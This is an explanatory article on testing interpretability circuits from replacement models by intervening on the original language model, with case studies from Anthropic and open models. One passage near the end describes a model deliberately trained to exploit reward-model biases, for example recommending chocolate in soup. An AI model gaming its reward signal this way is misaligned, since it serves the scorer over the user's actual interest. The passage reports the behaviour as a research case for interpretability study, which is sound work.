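# Testing circuit claims from replacement models by intervening on the original network

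## What a replacement model is and why its circuits must be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Much of the work is finding circuits, which are small sets of internal parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The native parts of a large language model are hard to read, so many researchers train a more readable network to imitate pieces of the original. They put this network in place of those pieces and trace circuits through the result, called a replacement model.

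Such circuits have become easy to produce. By the time of a 2025 review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 circuit graphs. Strictly, each graph describes the replacement model. Nobody can tell from the graph alone whether it also describes the original network, so someone has to change the original and see whether the predicted effect appears.

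### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each token a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In slightly simplified notation:

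$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens. It uses these weights to copy a linear transformation of the residual stream at those positions to the current one. The MLP processes each position separately through a layer of nonlinear neurons. The model normalizes the input to both attention and the MLP by dividing the residual stream by a measure of its size.

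After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because every step only adds to the residual stream, its final vector is the sum of the contributions from all the earlier steps, so we can ask which of them raised a given logit.

### Features, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for a circuit. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent different features then have to overlap.

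Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to pull them apart. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind a widely used open-source library, give the general form:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is a vector of activations from the model, $f$ is a function that never returns negative values, and $\hat{h}'$ is an estimate of some target vector $h'$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the feature's encoder direction, determines when the feature is active. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it writes into the network when active. There are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in $h$, and training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. Researchers (or another language model)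 label a feature from the texts that activate it most.

The kind of dictionary depends on what it is trained to predict. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicts its own input, so it re-describes activations that already exist. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on total feature activation. They valued transcoders because a dot product connects a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer, with no neurons to trace through in between.

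Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that set the current method, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the estimate of that layer's MLP output $y^\ell$:

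$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error $\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of roughly 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. The imitation is good but incomplete, so a lot depends on how one handles the missing part.

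### Running the substitute without help

One option is to ignore the reconstruction error. The replacement model proper does this by swapping every MLP for its CLT reconstruction and running attention as usual, with no corrections along the way. An error in an early layer then changes the inputs to later features, making them unlike anything in the training data, so the errors compound.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often this model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the two matched about 50% of the time. The match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test set contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, a filter meant to remove "boring" cases. The CLT also matched the original more often than per-layer transcoders (an ordinary transcoder for each layer)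 or raw neurons with those below a threshold set to zero. Still, on about half of these prompts the replacement model's top choice was a different token, which is a problem if the aim is to explain why the original chose the one it did.

### The local replacement model

For circuit tracing, therefore, researchers build a corrected version for one prompt at a time, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators.
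2. Swap each MLP for transcoder features.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. With these held constant, attention and normalization become linear operations.
4. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back in as a constant.

The output now equals the original model's exactly. But the constants in the fourth step are specific to that prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, states that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

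The gain is that almost everything has become linear. The only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to any feature, before its threshold, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph is a drawing of those sums. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits, and the error nodes, which stand for the differences added back in step four. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

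$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. For two features at the same token position, with ordinary transcoders and ignoring attention and normalization, $w_{s \to t}$ is just the dot product of the source's decoder direction with the target's encoder direction. The general formula for a CLT adds up everything the source writes before the target reads:

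$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The matrix $J$ accounts for every route from one place to the other through residual connections and frozen attention heads, but not through MLPs.

If a source feature has activation 4 and the weight to its target is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. If the target's incoming edges add up to 5, the source supplies two fifths of the target's input, and the graph implies that halving the source's activation would reduce that input from 5 to 4. Every edge implies a prediction like this, and a chain of edges implies one that spans several features.

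Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand into supernodes and treat each supernode as one unit of the circuit.

Tidying the graph still leaves two kinds of gap. First, error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. When the same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Second, the graph does not explain attention. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it leaves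 out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

### Why an exact match is no evidence of mechanism

It is tempting to take comfort from the exact match between the local replacement model and the original. There is none to take, because step four guarantees the match whatever the transcoder does. If the true MLP output is $y$ and the reconstruction is $\hat{y}$, the corrected output is

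$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

and this holds for every possible $\hat{y}$. A transcoder with random weights would pass. So would one that always returned zero, with the error nodes supplying the whole output.

A well-trained transcoder with small errors has much less of this problem, but still has it. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it elsewhere. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms. Many different procedures put a list in the same order, so the sorted list does not show which one ran. He thinks the field underestimated the step from SAEs to transcoders for this reason. An SAE describes what the activations contain, even if clumsily, whereas a transcoder replaces a computation and can have readable features and low error while computing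 its answer in another way. The two computations may then give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah also gives the best reason to hope that a transcoder works the same way as the original network. It has to match that network at every layer, after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each operation would probably be the same program. This argument seems right for per-layer transcoders but much weaker for CLTs, because a CLT feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The collapsed version is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original network really does work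 in stages. A 2026 conference paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argues that CLT training rewards such shortcuts.

### What the standard scores measure

Because the exact match is uninformative, researchers grade graphs by how much they rely on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the fraction of nodes' input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. It is the chance that a random walk backwards from the logit, choosing edges in proportion to their weight, reaches a token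 before an error node.

For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues list these values:

| Substitute (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness, so the CLT's much higher replacement score can hardly come from leaving much less unexplained at each node. It seems to come from shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step backwards has about an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 steps has about a 60% chance of avoiding them all. At 78% per step, 3.7 steps give about 40%. This is rough arithmetic across two different prompts, but the results are close to the reported scores. It also means that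 shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the original network takes them.

Scores have improved since. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still advises researchers to verify a CLT's fidelity on the model and task they are studying before drawing strong conclusions from its circuits.

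High replacement scores are less reassuring because the score does not always improve when other measures of a good substitute do. Contributors to the review by Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that the uncorrected replacement model's predictions would be closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

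In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that which substitute is better depends on the metric. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. Across several model families, the resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than transcoders did. But graphs built from sparsified neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of transcoders.

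The same paper also compares the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it imitates, which is closer to a test of mechanism. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its derivatives, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. In a late layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Olah warns that superposition blurs the MLP's true Jacobian, so even a faithful transcoder should not match it perfectly. But 0.3 is low, and it shows how a substitute can give nearly the right output and still respond differently when the input changes.

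None of the scores above would detect that difference. The replacement and completeness scores are computed entirely from the graph for one prompt, without any intervention. Top-token match compares two separate models, but only by their final answers. Shi and colleagues state as a general rule that the strongest claims about a feature require intervening on it and measuring how behaviour changes. For attribution graphs, that means intervening on the original network, for instance by constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers. The test is whether turning a feature down there changes the later features and the logits as the graph predicts.

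## How the original network is intervened on, and which predictions are at risk

The original network contains no transcoder features, so nobody can switch one off there directly. What researchers can do is take the vector that the feature would have written and add it to the original's activations, or subtract it. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, a test runs like this:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record the attention patterns and every MLP's input $x$ and output $y$.
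2. Apply the transcoder's encoder to $x$ to get the feature's activation $a$.
3. Choose a new value $a'$.
4. Multiply the difference by the feature's decoder direction $d$ and add the result to the recorded MLP output:

$$y' = y + (a' - a)\,d$$

5. Run the remaining layers of the original network, with its own MLPs.
6. Apply the later transcoders' encoders to the new residual stream, and compare the later features and the logits with those of the first run.

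Step four adds only the difference to the output, so the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, the error, stays unchanged. Replacing the whole output with an edited reconstruction would also remove the error, so a change in the logits might come from its absence rather than from the edit. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of circuits in an image generator, used both methods. To check whole graphs, it subtracted the feature's activation times its decoder direction from the original MLP's output at one position. In its case studies of generated images, it used the transcoder to compute the entire output of the layer that hosts the feature. Subtraction isolates the feature's effect better, unless the replacement method adds the error back.

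One could also run the same steps inside the local replacement model, but this would not validate the graph. Mazur and colleagues point out that the graph was extracted from that model, so the results would be consistent with it by definition.

Interventions are now easy to run. In the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues, the user specifies the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new value, and the library returns the new logits and feature activations. It is harder to decide which value to set and where to inject the change.

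### Choosing the new value

Researchers usually set the new value as a multiple $M$ of the old value $a$, so the injected vector is $(M-1)\,a\,d$. A feature that is inactive on the prompt needs an absolute value $b$ instead, because any multiple of zero is zero. Researchers usually base $b$ on the feature's activation on another prompt.

| Intervention | New value | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- |
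| Ablation | $0$ | $-a\,d$ |
| Negative steering with $M=-1$ | $-a$ | $-2a\,d$ |
| Adding an inactive feature | $b$ | $b\,d$ |
| Swapping feature 1 for inactive feature 2 | $M a_1$ and $b_2$ | $(M-1)\,a_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2$ |

Ablation is the easiest intervention to interpret because it tests what the network would do without the feature's contribution. But it often has too little effect to change the output, and Ameisen and colleagues commonly steered with a factor of −1 or lower. One problem with negative steering is that a transcoder feature can never have a negative activation, so the steering puts the network in a state that no value of that feature could describe.

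A standard attribution graph shows only active features, so researchers who add an inactive feature have no edge to check and must base their prediction on the role the feature plays elsewhere. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They suppressed features for the planned rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature that they had found in a separate poem. They tried this at one token position at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break, where the planning appears in the graph.

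A swap suppresses one set of features and adds another. Hanna and colleagues did this in the open model Gemma-2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They multiplied the activations of Texas features by −4. They also found California features with a matching prompt about Oakland and set them to ten times their original value, which presumably means their value on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to below 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303.

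I̶n̶ general, a swap puts more at risk than a suppression does.

Almost any damage to the network could make "Austin" less likely, but few kinds would make the network answer with the capital of California.

### Injecting a cross-layer feature without counting it twice

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the change can't be injected at a single place. Ameisen and colleagues avoid simply adding the feature's vector for each layer as the network runs forward, because this risks counting the feature's effect more than once.

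Suppose a CLT feature writes 1 unit of some vector to the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4. In the original network, layer 2 computes that unit, layer 3 copies it from layer 2, and layer 4 copies it from layer 3. If we subtract 1 unit at each layer during the forward pass, layer 2's output falls from 1 to 0. Layer 3 copies that 0, and the subtraction takes its output to −1. Layer 4 copies the −1, and the subtraction takes its output to −2. The ablation therefore removes 6 units in total, when it should have removed 3.

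Constrained patching solves this by computing all the altered outputs in advance, from the clean run. For every layer $\ell$ in a chosen range, the researcher fixes the MLP output at

$$y'^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

and lets the network run freely only after the last layer of the range. In the example, all three layers end at 0, as they should. Per-layer transcoders need the same care when a supernode covers several layers. If one Copenhagen feature excites another, subtracting the recorded contributions of both can remove part of the later one twice.

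The drawback is that the experimenter has to choose where the range ends. If it extended to the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed, and the experiment couldn't show how the network responds. If it ends early, the intervention leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. That's a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the reported effect larger than an arbitrary range would.

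Iterative patching, an alternative to constrained patching, recomputes the features inside the intervention range layer by layer. If the intervention lowers a feature at layer 1, the features at layer 2 take new values, then those at layer 3, and so on. At the end of the range, the researcher injects the resulting residual stream into the original network. This method captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can cascade because it encodes and decodes features repeatedly.

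A more basic problem with using iterative patching for validation is that the knock-on effects inside the patched range come from the replacement model, which is being tested. Only effects after that range are evidence about the original network. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Hanna and colleagues chose constrained patching over layers 16 to 21 for their Texas experiment.

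### What freezing attention removes from the test

Ameisen and colleagues also keep every attention pattern at its value from the clean run. This makes the comparison fair, since the graph was built on the same assumption. But it also prevents the intervention from changing where any head attends, even when it would do so if the patterns were free to change.

Where attention heads attend is sometimes the most important part of the computation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found heads whose attention to "banana" depended on whether the stated color was correct. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in the input that determines where these heads attend flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A test that freezes attention would miss this effect.

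Freezing can also hide the network's reaction to an intervention. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. They guess that the other heads otherwise compensate for the steered ones, a form of self-repair.

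Results from related interventions suggest that freezing attention patterns often removes little of an intervention's effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), whole-state patching, which replaces an entire internal state with one from another run, kept 0.90 of its effect when attention weights were frozen. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that freezing attention scores made steering a model toward refusal only 8.83% less effective.

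I would not lean on them too heavily for features, however.

  

In the same paper, learned interventions, which optimize the direction they change, caused side effects largely by changing attention weights. The paper's explanation is that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the head's score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. An ordinary ablation may never cause such a change, but steering a feature to several times its natural activation plausibly could.

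An experimenter can also let attention change in response to the intervention. In their check on whole graphs, Mazur and colleagues subtracted a feature and ran the otherwise unmodified image model. This is closer to how the model normally runs, but a failed prediction is harder to interpret because the graph does not cover changes in attention.

### Why a direct edge can hardly fail

Frozen attention has another consequence, and it limits what a successful intervention proves. Take a source feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, and suppose the patching range ends just before $t$ reads the residual stream. All MLP outputs between the two are fixed, and so are the attention patterns. If the normalization denominators stay fixed too, the injected vector can reach $t$ only through linear steps, and the input to $t$ changes by

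$$\Delta h_t = (a'_s - a_s)\,w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the one in the attribution graph. It is computed from the same decoder, attention patterns and encoder that the experiment uses. The experiment therefore repeats the calculation that produced the edge, and ablating $s$ lowers $t$'s input by exactly the edge's value.

An experiment can confirm a predicted direct effect of one feature on another even if the transcoder has learned nothing true. One could pick a decoder direction and an encoder direction at random, compute the edge between them, run the experiment and find the predicted change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that such direct interactions are "nearly forced" to be confirmed. If A excites B, they write, inhibiting A will inhibit B "for free". The real test is whether the change in B goes on to change C and the output.

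When the target lies beyond the patching range, the MLPs in between run freely and can add to the direct effect or cancel it. Lindsey and colleagues list two ways predictions about these targets can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a predicted indirect effect may not exist in the original network.

| Prediction under constrained patching | Can it fail? |
| --- | --- |
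| Direct effect on a feature within the range | No |
| Direct effect on a feature after the range | Yes, if other mechanisms overwhelm it |
| Knock-on effect within the range | Not tested, because the MLP outputs are fixed |
| Knock-on effect after the range | Yes |

Predictions of no effect are also at risk after the range. If a graph has two parallel paths, suppressing one should leave the other mostly unchanged, but the original network may connect them in a way the graph omits.

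Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and free of these artifacts. This seems right for features early in a circuit, whose influence must pass through several MLPs. It is less convincing for a late feature that directly promotes one word. The feature's decoder adds to that word's logit through a fixed linear map, so suppressing a "say Austin" feature in the last few layers should make "Austin" less likely almost regardless of how the network chose it.

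### A chain of three features

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C, with these invented numbers:

- A writes to the MLP output of layer 3 and has activation 4.
- B reads at layer 5, writes to that layer's MLP output and has activation 5. The weight from A to B is 0.5.
- C reads at layer 8 and has activation 9. The weight from B to C is 1.5.

There is no direct edge from A to C, and all three features stay above their thresholds throughout. (This matters because a feature can't fall below zero. If B started at 1, it could lose only 1.)

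If a researcher ablates A with a patching range of layers 3 and 4, B's activation must fall by 4 × 0.5 = 2, from 5 to 3. That activation is only a value the researcher computes by applying an encoder to the residual stream, and the arithmetic determines it.

The original network's MLP at layer 5 now receives the changed input. If it responds as its transcoder would, it writes 2 fewer units of B's decoder direction, and C falls by 2 × 1.5 = 3, from 9 to 6. But the real neurons may write B's decoder direction because of something else in the prompt and not depend on A. In that case, B's reading still drops to 3 but C stays at 9, and the experiment refutes the chain.

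So a fall of 3 in C is evidence, but it doesn't yet show that the effect went through B. Neurons in layer 6 might respond to A's vector directly and lower C by the same amount, along a route that the transcoders missed. We can separate the two possibilities by ablating A again while keeping layer 5's MLP output at its value from the clean run, which holds B's contribution fixed. C then stays at 9 if the influence runs through B, and falls to 6 if it bypasses B.

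| Intervention | C if A acts through B | C if A bypasses B | C if A has no effect on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ablate A | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Ablate A, hold layer 5's output fixed | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Subtract 2 units of B's vector directly | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows why checking a circuit edge by edge is not enough. Subtracting B's vector lowers C in every column because B → C is a direct edge. A researcher could confirm that intervening on A lowers B and that intervening on B lowers C, and still be wrong about the chain, because neither experiment tests whether the network's own layer 5 passes the change along.

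Holding B fixed requires fixing what layer 5 actually writes. Adding back the 2 units that B's reading lost is wrong, because if the ablation did not change layer 5's output, the layer is still writing those units. The extra 2 would then raise C by 3 and cancel the effect of the bypass, so C would end at 9 in both cases.

With constrained patching, holding layer 5 fixed means extending the range from layers 3–4 to layers 3–5. Ameisen and colleagues used a version of this comparison on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". According to the graph, "Analytics" features act mainly through intermediate features, such as "say DA", in layers 13 and beyond. The researchers therefore expected that, as they moved the end of the range later, the effect of steering "Analytics" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a range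 that covers the intermediate features prevents them from changing. Any indirect route would produce some shrinkage, since fewer layers remain free to respond, so the layer where the shrinkage begins is the more specific prediction.

Fixing all of layer 5 also blocks any bypass through its other neurons, and the effect of blocking that bypass would look like an effect of B. A more precise test would fix only the part of the layer's output that lies along B's decoder direction. The general technique is path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as confining an intervention to a specific path and leaving the rest of the network untouched.

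### How independent the test is of the transcoder

Even a well-designed test of a knock-on effect relies on the transcoder to define what A is. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider whether this makes the test circular and conclude that it is partly independent. In the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features came from the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement model misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the original model. However, the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld consider the problem "reduced and not removed".

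This assessment is fair, but the degree of independence varies with the prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a framework for evaluating causal claims about networks, helps explain why. Testing a simpler model against the original requires one map that translates the original's states into the simpler model's terms, and another that translates interventions on the simpler model into interventions on the original. With transcoders, the encoder translates the states and the decoder translates the interventions.

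Testing a direct edge between features provides essentially no independent check, because the transcoder supplies both the decoder used to make the change and the encoder used to measure its effect, and everything in between is linear. Testing a knock-on effect on a later feature uses the same two maps, but the change has to pass through the original network's MLPs. Testing an effect on the output that passes through later MLPs requires only the decoder, because the logits can be read without an encoder, so this is the most independent of the three tests. The Sacramento result is persuasive largely because it is of this kind, at least to the extent that the California features did not promote "Sacramento" directly.

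Šekrst and Geld go further at one point and write that the check would have refuted an incorrect explanation of the Dallas case. This is too strong as a general rule. In the invented example, if A bypasses B, the chain through B is wrong but still passes the plain ablation. Failing the check doesn't prove an explanation wrong either, because a correct chain can appear to fail if the dictionary omits some of the features involved or the network compensates for the ablation.

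The remaining problem is that an intervention can succeed even when the feature only roughly matches what the network uses. Suppose the original network represents Texas with a direction $u$, and the transcoder's Texas feature writes a direction $d$ that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Removing 5 units of $d$ also removes 3 units along $u$, which may well be enough to change the answer. Removing the rest of $d$ may also disturb something unrelated. A stronger intervention can make up for a worse match, so success at a high steering factor is weaker evidence that the feature is the right unit.

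Independence also depends on what the researchers decide before they see the results. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they could not keep regrouping features until an experiment worked. The patching range and steering strength are harder to defend as independent choices, because Ameisen and colleagues often chose them by looking for an effect.

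## Case studies of single prompts in Anthropic's models

Two Anthropic papers from March 2025, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, established this approach to testing circuits. Both study one prompt at a time, and most of their results agree with the attribution graphs. How strongly this agreement supports the graphs depends on whether the results could easily have come out differently, and on how the researchers chose their prompts and settings.

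### Acronyms, basketball and addition

The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each start a path. On each path, features for the word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place (such as "say D_"), and these promote a "say DAG" supernode and the answer. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

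They reversed the activations of one supernode at a time. Suppressing a word's supernode lowered the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the "say DA_" supernode. The first result was nearly certain in advance, because direct edges connect each word to its first-letter features. The drop in "say DA_" is better evidence, at least if the influence had to pass through the first-letter features. Suppressing some supernodes, such as "say _A", made little difference to the answer at this strength (a steering factor of −1), though suppressing "say _A" did matter at −5.

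The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through "say a sport" features and raises the logits of sports in general, including football. The other runs from Michael Jordan features through basketball features and raises the basketball logit while lowering the football logit. If the paths are parallel, suppressing one should weaken the answer but have little effect on the other. As predicted, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the basketball logit and a comparatively small one on the other supernode.

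Only half of this result is informative, though. Suppressing features on "sport" can't change features on the name, because "sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt and attention only reads from the current and earlier tokens. Influence could have flowed the other way, but the "sport" features stayed mostly intact without the Michael Jordan features.

The addition study used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In its graph, one path works out the last digit while other parallel paths estimate the size of the sum. In the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". The researchers call the feature for adding the two numbers a lookup table feature, because it seems to hold one entry of the addition table. The other paths produce estimates such as "the sum is near 92". Together, the paths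 give 95.

Reversing either the "ends in 6" or the "ends in 9" features suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path, including "near 92", mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number suppressed the size path and left the last-digit path intact. These results support the graph because several of them match its predictions of no effect.

The model's answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, it confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this is the result of keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. They rightly warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". If suppression produced a random wrong last digit, each prediction would have a one-in-nine chance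 of being correct, and at least one of the two would be correct about 21% of the time. Both answers do have a 9 in the tens place, which fits the claim that the model estimates the size of the sum separately.

Lindsey and colleagues report a more convincing result for the same lookup feature in a context that does not look like arithmetic. The feature is also active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The citation is to volume 36, and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the last digit of the year again comes from adding 6 and 9. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through later features for the sum. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

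The 98 result only resembled this kind of result. Here the correct digit was known from arithmetic before the experiment, and much of the influence passed through intermediate features, a part of the circuit that direct edges can't confirm.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the graph, it both identifies the state as Texas and uses a memorized association between the two cities. One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", where it meets another path from "capital" through "say a capital". Other edges run directly from Dallas features to Austin features, bypassing Texas.

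When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" supernode, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell and "say a capital" stayed largely the same. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" fell, while "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. Unlike in the Michael Jordan study, word order doesn't guarantee either prediction of no effect, so both could have failed.

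The researchers then built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues later repeated this experiment in Gemma-2 2B. The Anthropic team also substituted features for other places. Those that were not U.S. states needed larger injections, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

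The swap shows that the model *can* take the state from the Texas features, since the answer "Sacramento" would be hard to explain if they played no part in the computation. It does not show how much of the ordinary answer comes through these features and how much comes from the direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Another case in the same paper involved a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias is a preference for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and ordinary recipe features contributed more. Yet negative steering on the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who saw only the steering result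 might have concluded that the bias features were the main cause.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to pick a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. This fits the finding that steering changes the last word only when applied at the line break.

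A less obvious claim from the graph is that the planned word shapes the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording at that point to one that leads up to "habit". This is better evidence of planning than a change in the last word, because a feature that only promoted the word "rabbit" could change the end of the line but would not be expected to change the middle.

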